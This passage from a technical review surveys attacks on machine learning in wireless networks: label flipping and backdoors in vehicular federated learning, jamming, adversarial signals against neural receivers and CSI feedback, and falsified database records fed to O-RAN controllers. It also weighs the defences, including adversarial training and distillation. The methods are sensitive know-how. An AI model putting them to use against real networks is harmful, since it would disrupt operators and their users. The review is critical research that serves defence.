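| Vehicles attacked | 25% of labels flipped | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.9% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| 47 | 75.8% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| 70 | 75.4% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 53.1% |

Accuracy fell below what unattacked vehicles achieved alone only with full flipping at half of the vehicles with data. A real attacker wouldn't know which vehicles were most accurate, but could observe which ones were well connected. Attacking 47 vehicles that tended to belong to large connected clusters did even more harm, lowering accuracy to 61.0 per cent.

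Demir and colleagues conclude that the damage spreads over several hops, but they don't break accuracy down by distance from the attacked vehicles, and the averages alone can't prove this spread. With 25 vehicles fully poisoned, average accuracy fell from 80.0 to 73.8 per cent. The same fall would occur if each of those vehicles lost about 24 percentage points and the others lost none.

Their tests that combined poisoning with jamming provide better evidence. When the same 47 well-connected vehicles were both poisoned and jammed, average accuracy was 63.4 per cent, compared with 61.0 per cent when they were only poisoned. Jamming apparently protected the other vehicles by isolating the poisoned ones. The difference is small, though, and some other combinations of jamming and poisoning did more harm than poisoning alone.

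Jamming by itself can at worst leave each vehicle to train alone. Isolating the ten vehicles that did best in joint training had little effect, but isolating 50 reduced average accuracy to 74.1 per cent. In *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023) also found that jamming could significantly reduce performance in a network of nodes that classify radio signals. Their attacker either cuts a limited number of chosen links or places jammers that each reach only nearby nodes.

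A follow-up study of the same vehicle network, *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), tested backdoors. The attacker set the position in some malicious messages to the coordinates (0, 0) and labelled them harmless. When a single vehicle trained alone, altering 10 per cent of its data made it accept 94 per cent of malicious messages with this trigger. In peer-to-peer training, attacking ten vehicles made vehicles across the network accept an average of just over 20 per cent of these messages, and reaching 90 per cent required attacking 70 vehicles.

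Demir and colleagues take this as evidence that peer-to-peer training is more resilient, but they compare one victim with the average of a whole network. If ten attacked vehicles trained alone and all behaved like the one tested, they would accept nearly all the triggered messages and the other 84 would accept very few, so the network average would be about 11 per cent. By this rough estimate, exchanging models protects the attacked vehicles but makes the rest more vulnerable.

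The study also tested filters that remove suspicious samples before training. The filter for flipped labels caught 78 per cent of the altered samples but flagged 27 per cent of harmless ones. Such a filter works only if the attacker controls a vehicle's data and not its software, because an attacker who controls the software can switch the filter off and send any model.

### What each design gives up

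The designs differ in what they save and in who can still inspect an update.

| Design | Slots per parameter, or other saving | What anyone can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transmissions to a server | One slot per device | Every update |
| Plain over-the-air aggregation | One slot in total | Only the sum |
| Over-the-air aggregation in groups | One slot per group | One sum per group |
| Type-based multiple access | One slot per permitted value | How many devices sent each value |
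| Peer-to-peer training | No server that can fail or become a bottleneck | Each node sees its neighbours' models |

Over-the-air aggregation saves bandwidth but still depends on a server, which remains a single point of failure. Defences for this method restore some ability to inspect updates, but they use part of the bandwidth saved.

Peer-to-peer nodes can apply robust rules, but only to a few models at a time. In the five-node line, B could take the median of its own value and those of A and C, which would stop A's error from spreading beyond B. But if A and C were both malicious, they would outvote B, and no other honest node would receive A's model, so none could check it.

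Pan and Tang propose having a few well-placed nodes test their neighbours' models with secret random inputs. This restores some of the inspection that a server could do, without requiring every node to run tests. It also gives an attacker a reason to compromise those nodes first.

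## Adversarial radio signals

A model trained on sound data by honest clients can still fail when someone transmits the right signal at it. The attacker adds a small signal, the *perturbation*, to whatever the model receives. If $x$ is the received signal, $y$ the correct output and $F$ the model's loss, the attacker wants

$$\max_{\delta}\;F(x+\delta,\,y)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

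where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon^2$ is the most energy the attacker can put into it.

Most studies state the limit on the attacker's power as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of the attacker's signal relative to the legitimate one. At -10 dB the attacker's signal has a tenth of the legitimate signal's power, and at -20 dB a hundredth. Some studies measure the ratio at the transmitters, some at the receiver's antennas and some at the model's input, after the receiver has processed the signal. The same attack can have very different PSRs at these points, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable.

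### Why direction matters

Suppose a detector multiplies each of 3,600 inputs by a weight of +1 or -1 and adds up the results. An attacker changes every input by +0.01 or -0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the changes push the score in the same direction, raising it by $3{,}600\times0.01=36$. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by $\sqrt{3{,}600}\times0.01=0.6$. The matched changes therefore have about 60 times the effect of random changes with the same energy.

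A perturbation of norm $\varepsilon$ changes the output of a linear model with weights $w$ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, which happens when it points in the same direction as $w$. Random noise of the same energy typically changes the output by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Noise therefore needs $d$ times the energy to match the aligned perturbation, or 35.6 dB more for 3,600 inputs.

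A neural network behaves almost linearly for small enough changes to its input, with the gradient in place of $w$. Here the gradient lists the slope of the loss for each input instead of each parameter, and the attacker changes the inputs in the direction that increases the loss.

### One step or many

The simplest attack, the *fast gradient method*, spends the whole energy limit on one step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x F}{\lVert\nabla_x F\rVert}.$$

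A common variant uses only the sign of each slope and changes every input by the same amount, as in the example with 3,600 inputs.

The gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, and a large step may overshoot. *Projected gradient descent* therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If the perturbation exceeds the energy limit, the method shrinks it back:

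$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left[\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla F(\delta^{(t)})}{\lVert\nabla F(\delta^{(t)})\rVert}\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ the shrinking. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs.)

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, compared the two methods on models that recognise a transmitter by the small manufacturing flaws in its signal. They recorded ten transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio technology for sensors, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. At a PSR of -54 dB, or four millionths of the signal's power, the one-step attack made one model misidentify 87.2 per cent of packets and the iterated attack 96.2 per cent. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect. Ma and colleagues added the perturbations to the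 processed data just before the model, so these figures don't measure the power an attacker's transmitter would need.

### From modulation classifiers to receivers

Research on such attacks in radio goes back to Sadeghi and Larsson's *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018). They attacked a network that recognises a signal's modulation, both with and without knowledge of its parameters, and found it extremely vulnerable. They also suggested that other learned parts of a radio link might have the same weakness, since anyone can transmit on an open channel.

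According to *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024), researchers regard a perturbation as imperceptible if it is weaker than the receiver's background noise. The paper proposes what it describes as the first defence for modulation classifiers, which includes training with softened labels and added random noise. Later attacks had other targets. For example, *SATversary* (2025) uses gradient descent to find jamming signals that confuse a system that recognises satellite transmitters.

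It was unclear whether the early results on modulation classifiers would apply to neural receivers. A classifier outputs one label per recording, whereas a receiver has to recover thousands of bits, and an error-correcting decoder can repair some of its mistakes.

### A neural receiver with a decoder behind it

Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, tested this combination in a simulated 5G link from a phone to a base station with two antennas. The phone expands each block of 1,392 bits to 2,784 coded bits for error correction. The block arrives as 3,584 complex numbers, one for each time slot, frequency and antenna (14 × 128 × 2). They attacked two receivers, NeuralReceiver with 4.86 million parameters and a reduced version of DeepRx with 0.64 million, using an attacker that knows all the parameters.

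The standard attack measures the loss on the decoded bits and traces the gradient back through the decoder and the receiver. It did hardly any better than Gaussian noise of the same power, and running it for 100 steps did no better than running it for one. A tester who tried only this attack might have concluded that the receivers were as robust to crafted signals as to noise.

In fact the attack had lost its gradient. The decoder works in rounds. In each round it updates the score for a bit using the scores of other bits that share a parity check with it, meaning that together they must contain an even number of ones. It combines two scores $a$ and $b$ into

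$$2\tanh^{-1}\!\big(\tanh(a/2)\tanh(b/2)\big).$$

Scores of 10 and 2 give 1.9997. If the attacker lowers the 10 to 9, the result is 1.9991, a change of less than 0.001. Multiplying such small slopes over ten rounds shrinks the gradient further. For NeuralReceiver, the gradient was about $10^{-3}$ when Saini and colleagues measured the loss after the first round, and about $10^{-7}$ when they measured it after the fifth. For DeepRx, it had dropped to $10^{-9}$ by the fourth.

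This is *gradient masking*, in which harmful inputs exist but the gradient no longer points to them. Saini and colleagues attribute it to the formula for combining scores. The loss may also contribute. Successful decoding raises the scores, and the slope of the loss for a correct bit with score $\ell$ is $1/(1+e^{\ell})$, which is only about $10^{-7}$ at a score of 16. Their measurements don't separate the two causes.

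They avoided the problem by measuring the loss before the decoder:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\;2-s_j\ell_j),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the receiver's score for coded bit $j$, and $s_j$ is +1 if the true bit is 1 and -1 if it is 0. A bit that the receiver gets right with a score of 2 or more adds nothing. A hesitant correct score of 1 adds 1, and a wrong score of 3 adds 5. The attack therefore works on the bits the receiver is unsure of and pushes them towards confident mistakes, which do the decoder the most harm. A second new attack adds up the losses after every decoding round, so that the early rounds, where the gradient is still strong, guide it.

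The table shows how much power each signal needed to make half of NeuralReceiver's blocks fail. Saini and colleagues designed the perturbations on one set of simulated radio channels and tested them on another.

| Signal | PSR at the antennas | Share of the legitimate power |
|---|---|---|
| Loss measured before the decoder | -10 dB | 10% |
| Loss measured after every round | -5 dB | 32% |
| Gaussian noise | -1.5 dB | 71% |

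The 8.5 dB gap between the best attack and noise is a factor of about seven in power. DeepRx was 1 to 3 dB more resistant. At -8 dB, noise did not raise the failure rate, while the best attack made 63 per cent of blocks fail on NeuralReceiver and 29 per cent on DeepRx.

When Saini and colleagues tested the perturbations on the channels they had designed them for, almost every block failed, even at -12 dB. But in that test the attack also exploits the exact noise and the transmitted bits, which nobody could know in advance. The results on new channels are a better guide, and they fall far short of the 35.6 dB in the linear example, probably because an attacker who doesn't know the channel can't align a signal well with it.

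The best perturbation put most of its energy into the time slots that carry *pilots*, known signals from which a receiver estimates the channel. Pilots stay in the same slots even when the channel changes, which would explain why this attack worked on new channels. However, Saini and colleagues added the perturbation directly to the signal at the antennas. They describe the result as a weakness of the receiver model and do not claim that anyone could transmit such an attack.

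### Correct bits that describe a false channel

Pilots are also the vulnerable part of learned CSI feedback. Each base station antenna sends a pilot on its own frequencies, and the phone bases its compressed channel report on these pilots.

Suppose a base station has two antennas, each with a channel gain of 1 to a phone. It should split its power equally between them so that their signals add up at the phone. An attacker transmits on the second antenna's pilot frequencies, and the attacker's signal reaches the phone with an amplitude of -1, which cancels the pilot. The phone measures a gain of 0 for the second antenna and reports gains of 1 and 0. The report's checksum still matches, because it only confirms that the bits arrived as the phone sent them. The base station then puts all its power into the first antenna, and the phone receives half the power it could have had.

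*Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this attack with a 32-antenna base station and 208-bit reports. The attacker also has 32 antennas and knows the encoder, the decoder, the phone's estimation method and the pilots. It doesn't know the current channel from the base station to the phone, or its own channel to the phone beyond general statistics. A generator network, trained beforehand on random channels with those statistics, produces the attack signal.

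Reconstruction error is the squared error of the reconstructed channel relative to the channel's squared size, so at 0 dB the error is as large as the channel itself. In the table below, the attacker has a strong direct path to the phone and transmits 40 per cent as much energy as the base station during the pilots (a PSR of -4 dB).

| Signal during the pilots | Error at the phone | Error at the base station | Data rate (bit/s/Hz) |
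|---|---|---|---|
| None | -22.75 dB | -10.83 dB | 3.290 |
| Gaussian noise | -16.30 dB | -10.31 dB | 3.277 |
| Noise aimed along the direct path | -2.73 dB | -4.45 dB | 2.988 |
| Fixed signal optimised against the phone's estimate | 5.63 dB | -1.82 dB | 2.662 |
| Generated signal optimised against the base station's reconstruction | 2.80 dB | 0.84 dB | 2.429 |

The signal that caused the largest error at the phone did less damage at the base station than the generated signal did. The encoder and decoder have learned what real channels look like, so they probably remove some of an error that doesn't resemble one. An attacker who wants to mislead the base station therefore has to optimise for the error that remains after compression.

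The data rate fell by 26 per cent, much less than you might expect from an error of 0.84 dB. The rate depends on where the base station aims its beam, and errors in the channel's overall strength don't affect the aim. But the calculation covers only one phone and leaves out any interference the badly aimed beam causes for others.

A PSR of -4 dB also understates the attack's strength. With 32 antennas and a direct path, the attacker can focus its signal on the phone. In the study's channel model, this multiplies the energy that arrives by about 29, to roughly 12 times the energy of the real pilots. The pilots get no such boost because each comes from a single antenna. A phone that checked the total power of its pilots might well detect the attack, but Zhai and colleagues did not test this.

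Without a direct path, an attacker who knows only the channel's statistics has no fixed direction to aim in, and the error at the base station was just -8.59 dB. The error rose to 1.27 dB when the attacker knew its exact channel to the phone.

### Learned transmitters and receivers

A *wireless autoencoder* uses a neural network in the transmitter as well as the receiver. The first network turns the message into a radio signal, the second turns the received signal back into the message, and the designer trains the two together. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Sadeghi and Larsson that adversarial signals could do more damage to such a system than jamming.

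Jiang and colleagues simulated four attackers with 16 antennas each, each targeting a different receiver. Signals meant for one receiver leak to the others, and the added interference might reveal the attack. One network therefore sets each attacker's power according to where the receivers are. A second network generates the perturbation from the attacker's current channel and beam direction. A third network learns to distinguish attacked signals from normal ones, and the generator learns to evade this detection.

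The combination caused more decoding failures than five earlier attacks and changed the received waveform less. Using only the generator changed the waveform even less but caused fewer failures, so the attackers still had to accept less damage to conceal the attack better.

Jiang and colleagues call the attacks "undetectable" in their subtitle, but their main evidence is that the waveforms with and without the attack are similar. A real receiver has no attack-free copy for comparison, so it would have to look for other signs, and they did not test an independent detector. They also assumed that the attackers were synchronised and well informed, and they did not compare their method with plain noise. The result matters less for early 6G than the attack on neural receivers, because 3GPP has settled on the 5G family of waveforms, which leaves no obvious place for a signal designed by a neural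 network.

### What a real transmitter has to overcome

Unless attackers can alter the measurements in a controller's database, they have to send their perturbation over the air, and the channel changes it on the way. In a linear model, an aligned perturbation has no effect if the attacker's channel shifts its phase by 90 degrees, and it helps the receiver if the shift is 180 degrees.

The attacker also has less freedom than simulations often assume. Saini and colleagues chose a separate value for each of the receiver's two antennas. A transmitter with one antenna can choose only half as many values, 1,792, and its channel determines how each one arrives at the two antennas. Saini and colleagues point out that the receiver may be able to estimate that channel, which might help it suppress the attack.

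An attacker who does not know the channel can optimise the signal over many random channels, as Zhai and colleagues did. Their signal still did substantial damage when they trained it on channel statistics somewhat different from the real ones. At the same transmit power, the error was 2.04 dB, compared with 2.83 dB for a signal trained on the correct statistics. But all these channels had a direct path, and without one the method lost most of its effect.

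Timing can be just as hard. A late signal has a different phase shift at each frequency. In Zhai and colleagues' system, which has 1,024 frequencies spaced 15 kHz apart, a delay of 65 nanoseconds rotates the phase by a full circle across the band. In a linear model that gives every frequency the same weight, the signal's effects at different frequencies then cancel completely. Radio waves travel about 20 metres in that time, so a reflection off a building could cause enough delay. Zhai and colleagues assumed accurate timing, as did Saini and colleagues.

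Ma and colleagues tested a less demanding case. A LoRa packet starts with eight identical sections, and their simulated attacker used the first two to synchronise. After a further delay of up to a millisecond, it transmitted a *universal perturbation*, one fixed signal that works on many different packets. The perturbation therefore missed between 25 and about 37 per cent of the opening sections. It worked less well than a perfectly aligned signal but better than transmitting continuously without synchronising, and the attacker could recover much of the lost effectiveness by using more power.

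The attacker may not know the model's parameters either. Ma and colleagues trained surrogate models on one group of transmitters and used them to attack models trained on another group. Even with the synchronisation delay and a surrogate of a different network type from the target, the attack misled one model on 81.7 per cent of packets at a PSR of -18 dB at the model's input. In a separate test with perfect timing, success ranged from 49 to 90 per cent depending on the surrogate.

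These tests used real recordings, but the transmitters stood two metres from the receiver with nothing in between, and Ma and colleagues added the perturbations by computer. Experiments with real transmissions are rarer. *SATversary* describes one that used eight software-defined radios (radios that a computer can reprogram). The system learned by trial and error to get an attacker's messages past a classifier, and its only feedback was whether the classifier accepted each message.

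In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, Sanon, Sant and Schotten rank attacks by practicality. They describe white-box attacks as the least practical, yet rate the one-step gradient attack, which they list as white-box, as realistic because it is fast and takes little compute. Being easy to compute doesn't give an attacker the model's parameters, so this rating isn't convincing unless the attacker has a good surrogate model.

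### Why not simply jam?

Someone who only wants to cut a connection may not need any of this. A noise transmitter works without a model or precise timing.

A crafted signal can save a jammer power, but perhaps less than the reported figures suggest. Against NeuralReceiver, it needed 8.5 dB less power than Gaussian noise, or about a seventh as much, but the noise was spread evenly over the whole block, which is an inefficient way to jam. If pilots occupy two of the 14 time slots, as is common in 5G, a jammer that transmits only in those slots can put seven times the power into each for the same total power. That factor is as large as the crafted signal's whole advantage. Saini and colleagues did not test such a jammer, so it's unclear how much of the 8.5 dB comes from the shape of the signal and how much from hitting the pilots.

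The CSI experiment is a fairer comparison because all its signals fall on the pilots. The aimed noise and the generated signal also reached the phone with energies within about 0.1 dB of each other. The noise reduced the data rate by 0.30 bit/s/Hz and the generated signal reduced it by 0.86, so the shape of the signal nearly tripled the loss here.

Crafted signals can also be harder to notice. At the noise level Saini and colleagues simulated, their best perturbation made half the blocks fail with about a third of the power of the background noise, while Gaussian noise needed about twice the background's power. But an operator who saw half the blocks fail would investigate even if the spectrum looked normal. The CSI attack leaves fewer such signs, because the reports pass their checks and the phone just seems to have a poor connection.

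The clearest reason to craft a signal is that the attacker can choose which error the model makes. Ma and colleagues tried to make a model attribute every packet to one device. They succeeded with 21.3 per cent of packets at a PSR of -30 dB, 71.6 per cent at -25 dB and 98.9 per cent at -5 dB, measured at the model's input. An attacker could use this to pass as an authorised device. Noise can't reliably produce a chosen error, and at -18 dB it caused hardly any identification errors.

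### Adversarial training and its price

The usual defence is adversarial training. Zhai and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on both normal and attacked pilots, against a generator that kept learning too:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g}\;\lambda L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{attacked}}(\theta,g).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the encoder and decoder, $g$ for those of the generator, and $\lambda$ for the weight given to normal operation, usually 0.5. The generator takes two steps to increase the error, then the encoder and decoder take one to reduce it.

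With a direct path and a PSR of -4 dB, this training lowered the error from 0.84 to -3.55 dB against the original generator. But a real attacker could adapt to the defence. When Zhai and colleagues trained a new generator against the finished system, the error rose to -2.31 dB, which cut the improvement from 4.39 to 3.15 dB. A different attack, also newly optimised, produced a slightly higher error of -2.06 dB. Across six combinations of channel and power, the improvement against new generators ranged from 2.40 to 3.79 dB.

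Re-optimising the attack also helps to expose defences that only mask the gradient. The decoder in Saini and colleagues' experiment masked the gradient by accident. The standard attack failed until they designed a loss to get around the masking, so rerunning that attack unchanged wouldn't have been enough.

Training on easier disturbances was much less effective. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training, the undefended system had an error of 2.46 dB under attack. Training with Gaussian noise reduced the error only to 2.32 dB, training against a fixed generator reduced it to 1.15 dB, and training against a generator that kept adapting reduced it to -2.25 dB. The undefended system in this comparison had extra training on normal data, which made it more accurate than the undefended system in the main test when there was no attack, but more vulnerable when there was.

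At -4 dB, even the successful defence restored only about 18 per cent of the data rate lost to the attack. It raised the rate from 2.429 to 2.586 bit/s/Hz, compared with 3.290 without an attack. Zhai and colleagues also trained a separate system for each type of channel and attack power, neither of which an operator would know in advance.

Defended models can be less accurate when nobody attacks. In the comparison with equal training, the error without an attack rose from -12.28 to -10.29 dB, or from 5.9 to 9.4 per cent of the channel's squared size. Training only on attacked pilots raised it to 18.5 per cent. However, the defence barely reduced accuracy when there was no direct path.

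Sanon and colleagues say that training a robust model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. That seems far too high for the CSI defence, which starts from a trained network and adds two generator steps for each further step of training. They also cite a useful rule for deciding whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy. If a model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, its real accuracy is $0.99\times95=94.05$ per cent, so a robust replacement has to be at least that accurate.

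The same reasoning applies to the CSI defence, which adds 3.4 percentage points to the error without an attack but reduces the error under attack from 176 to 60 per cent of the channel's squared size. It therefore lowers the average error only if attackers interfere with more than about 3 per cent of the reports. An operator could reasonably leave it out of most cells and use it where attacks are likely.

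## False measurements and instructions given to network controllers

An attacker who can change measurements after a base station has recorded them avoids the difficulties of transmitting a crafted signal, which include the radio channel, exact timing and limited power. The xApps and rApps that manage base stations are vulnerable to such changes because they read measurements from shared databases. If a controller uses a language model, an attacker can also try to mislead it with text.

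### From the antenna to the control action

In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built the whole path from measurement to action on a small 4G/5G test network with a phone, a base station and a jammer. Their xApp checks the phone's signal for interference.

1. The base station stores the last 10 milliseconds of received signal and sends them when the controller asks.
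2. A processing service turns them into a spectrogram, an image of 128 by 128 pixels that shows the signal's power by time and frequency.
3. The service writes the spectrogram to the controller's database.
4. The xApp reads the latest spectrogram and classifies it as "interference" or "no interference".
5. The xApp sends its verdict to a policy controller.
6. The policy controller instructs the base station. If there is no jammer, the base station uses the fastest transmission setting. If there is one, it adapts the setting to the conditions.

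A second version of the xApp reads statistics instead of images. It uses four measurements, such as signal quality and the share of data blocks that fail, over 15 successive time windows. This version is closer to what an operator could deploy, because the O-RAN ALLIANCE's usual way of dividing up a base station gives the controller statistics but no raw signal.

A malicious xApp with write access can replace the spectrogram in the database between steps 3 and 4. The false entry can leave out the jammer, which is difficult to do over the air because a transmitter can add energy to a spectrogram but can hardly remove any. The attacker can also set each value separately and falsify records from distant cells. However, every other application that reads the record also receives the false version, which could reveal the attack.

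An attacker with this much access may have easier options than falsifying data, since an xApp with permission to control the base station could order the fast setting itself. Falsifying data makes more sense if the attacker's application can write data but not send commands, or if the attacker wants another supplier's application to be blamed.

### What admission checks leave open

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) review how O-RAN admits applications. The supplier submits a signed package, and the controller checks the signature to make sure nobody has altered the package. The xApp receives a certificate signed by the operator, which it uses to identify itself and set up encrypted connections. The controller then grants it access to data according to its role or attributes such as its function. rApps go through a similar procedure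 in the operator's management platform.

These controls identify the supplier and limit what the application can reach, but a signed application can still contain malicious code. The supplier may be dishonest, or an intruder may have changed the code before the supplier signed it. Such code can stay inactive during admission tests and start working later, and most controllers don't monitor an application's behaviour after admitting it. Gajjar and colleagues compare this with phone app stores, where malicious apps often pass review.

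Excess permissions are another weakness. An interference detector needs to read spectrograms but not overwrite them. The database interface in the test network lets xApps read, write and modify stored data, so the operator has to restrict each application separately. Gajjar and colleagues cite data breaches at NTT Com and SK Telecom as evidence that operators make mistakes with access, but those breaches exposed customer data and don't show that anyone has attacked a network controller in this way.

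Software bugs may let an application bypass its permissions. Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, found that memory-safety errors, a common cause of such bypasses, made up 11 of the 21 weaknesses linked to the O-RAN vulnerabilities they analysed. They also found dozens of documented threats to the management platform, which hosts the rApps, but few or no experiments on it.

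Read access alone can help an attacker. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment in which an authorised recipient of the controller's analytics passed them to a jammer. Using them to transmit only at the right moments, the jammer could do about as much harm as one that transmits constantly, with much less energy.

### An attacker who knows the model

Chiejina and colleagues gave their malicious xApp write access to the database and full knowledge of the interference detector. The xApp altered each record with either the one-step gradient attack or five steps of projected gradient descent, changing no input value by more than $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the detector's accuracy fell from 98 to 0 per cent for the image version and from 97.9 to 3.7 per cent for the statistics version. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent if both answers were equally common, so the attacker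 was in effect choosing the detector's answer.

The changes to the spectrogram were already visible at $\varepsilon=0.03$, but people don't inspect spectrograms that a controller processes within a second. A more serious limitation is that the white-box attack requires the parameters of a supplier's model, which open interfaces between products don't reveal. Chiejina and colleagues nevertheless call the attack highly practical because O-RAN is open.

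### A surrogate and a universal perturbation

Gajjar and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their attacker reads the same spectrograms as the xApp, sees its outputs and trains a surrogate model on these pairs. They trained the surrogate on 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with a jammer. Based on the study's timing figures, a new spectrogram arrives about every half-second, so an attacker could collect this many in about 25 minutes. For the same mix, a jammer would have to be active for half of that time, which might attract attention.

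The attacker could use the surrogate to compute a separate perturbation for each spectrogram, but the xApp may read a spectrogram before its perturbation is ready. The one-step attack took 1.4 seconds with a MobileNet surrogate and 4 seconds with a DenseNet surrogate, so the attacker would miss 64.5 and 87.5 per cent of the spectrograms respectively. These delays depend on the hardware, and a graphics processor could probably compute either perturbation in well under a second.

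The study avoids the delay by computing a universal perturbation in advance. The algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through the recorded spectrograms one by one. If adding the current perturbation to a spectrogram doesn't change the surrogate's classification, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the perturbation and trims the total to the size limit. It repeats this until the perturbation changes the classification of enough spectrograms. During the attack, the malicious xApp only adds the same values to each new record.

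The table shows the target xApp's accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the largest limit tested. "Agreement" is how often the surrogate's output matched the xApp's when there was no attack.

| Surrogate | Agreement | Accuracy with individual perturbations | Accuracy with a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the xApp | 98.9% | 1.7% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 22.1% | 37.3% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 38.2% | 59.8% |
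| Single layer | 62.3% | 47.2% | 72.0% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 25.8% | 76.4% |

A surrogate that copied the xApp closely didn't always produce an effective universal perturbation. ResNet's outputs matched the xApp's almost perfectly, but its perturbation did less harm than the one from the single-layer model, which was a poor copy. An attacker who can't test the perturbations on the real xApp wouldn't know which surrogate to choose.

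Gajjar and colleagues describe their attack as comparable to the white-box attack. That seems generous, because the universal perturbations had to be large. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit at which Chiejina and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent under every universal perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the results suggest, $\varepsilon=0.5$ lets the attacker change a pixel by up to half its range.

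A malicious xApp with this much freedom might not need a surrogate model. It could overwrite each new spectrogram with an old one recorded when no jammer was present. Gajjar and colleagues didn't test this simpler attack, so it's unclear how much the crafted perturbation adds. A small perturbation would be worth the effort mainly if something else checked the stored data.

Gajjar and colleagues tested how a universal perturbation from MobileNet affected the radio link. The xApp failed to detect the jammer correctly, so the base station kept using the fixed transmission setting. More data blocks failed and throughput fell. Individual perturbations did less consistent harm because many came too late. The paper shows these losses only in graphs, with no average or percentage.

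The losses also depend on how the test network works. Commercial base stations normally adapt their transmission settings to the channel continuously, but the test base station did so only when the xApp reported interference. The same mistake would probably do less harm in a network where the xApp's output is only advisory and the base station keeps adapting on its own.

### Switching off the wrong cells

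Gajjar and colleagues' second target was an rApp that saves power. In their emulated network, each sector has a coverage cell that reaches about 2 kilometres and two capacity cells that reach about 300 metres. The rApp reads how much of the radio capacity in these and neighbouring cells is in use, then chooses one of six actions, such as switching off both capacity cells. The attacker wants the rApp to choose a particular action, so the study uses a *targeted* universal perturbation. The algorithm is the same as before, except that each added change must produce the chosen action.

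The model was trained and attacked on 40 days of data from a real city's network, recorded every 15 minutes. The first three columns of results show how often the rApp chose the attacker's action, and the last shows how often it made any wrong choice.

| Surrogate | Attacker's action, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Attacker's action, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | Attacker's action, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Any wrong action, $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
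|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the rApp | 41.2% | 52.4% | 78.6% | 95.3% |
| MobileNet | 11.4% | 20.9% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet | 37.6% | 30.2% | 59.1% | 89.6% |
| DenseNet | 0.0% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 63.8% |
| Single layer | 18.6% | 20.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

A larger perturbation doesn't always work better. With DenseNet as the surrogate, the attack's success rate rose from 0 to 44.6 per cent as the perturbation grew, then fell to 32.4 per cent. Gajjar and colleagues attribute an earlier drop in DenseNet's results to values reaching the limit of their permitted range, where the algorithm cuts them off. MobileNet was the best surrogate for the rApp, whereas DenseNet had been the best for the xApp, apart from a model with the same design as the target.

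An attacker has less need for universal perturbations here because the rApp makes a decision only once every 15 minutes. Computing individual perturbations for 500 samples took just under 30 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that speed, one computer could cover about 250 sectors between decisions. A universal perturbation would mainly help against a larger network.

On the emulator, the attack switched off two of the six capacity cells during peak hours. Their users moved to the coverage cell, which was already serving other users, and download throughput dropped suddenly. The study again shows the drop only as a graph. The two cells were a large part of a small network, so the result is better evidence of the effect on the affected area than on a whole city.

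### Distillation and adversarial training

*Distillation* trains one model on another's answers. A classifier usually turns its raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities with

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. With scores of 4 for "interference" and 0 for "no interference", the probability of interference is 98 per cent at $T=1$ but only 60 per cent at $T=10$. Chiejina and colleagues trained a "teacher" model at a high temperature, then trained a "student" of the same design mostly on the teacher's softer probabilities. The hope is that the student's answers will change less abruptly when an attacker alters the input.

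Under attack, the distilled models were 96 per cent accurate on images and 98.3 per cent on statistics. The second figure is slightly higher than the undefended model's accuracy without an attack. The attack apparently no longer found harmful changes, perhaps because distillation masked the gradient, as the error-correcting decoder did in the attack on neural receivers.

A surrogate can get around this problem because it has its own gradient. Against the distilled image model, Gajjar and colleagues' attacker needed to raise the average change, apparently measured per pixel, by only 0.05. Adversarial training was a better defence because the attacker needed an increase of 0.16, but the attack still succeeded with an average change of 0.35. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is over a third of the range, so a simple check of the stored images might detect it.

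Chiejina and colleagues had ranked the two defences the other way round, possibly because the two studies did adversarial training differently. Chiejina and colleagues used altered examples of only one strength, $\varepsilon=0.02$, and tested attacks up to five times as strong. Gajjar and colleagues used seven strengths between 0.02 and 0.5, which added 10,500 altered spectrograms to the 1,500 originals.

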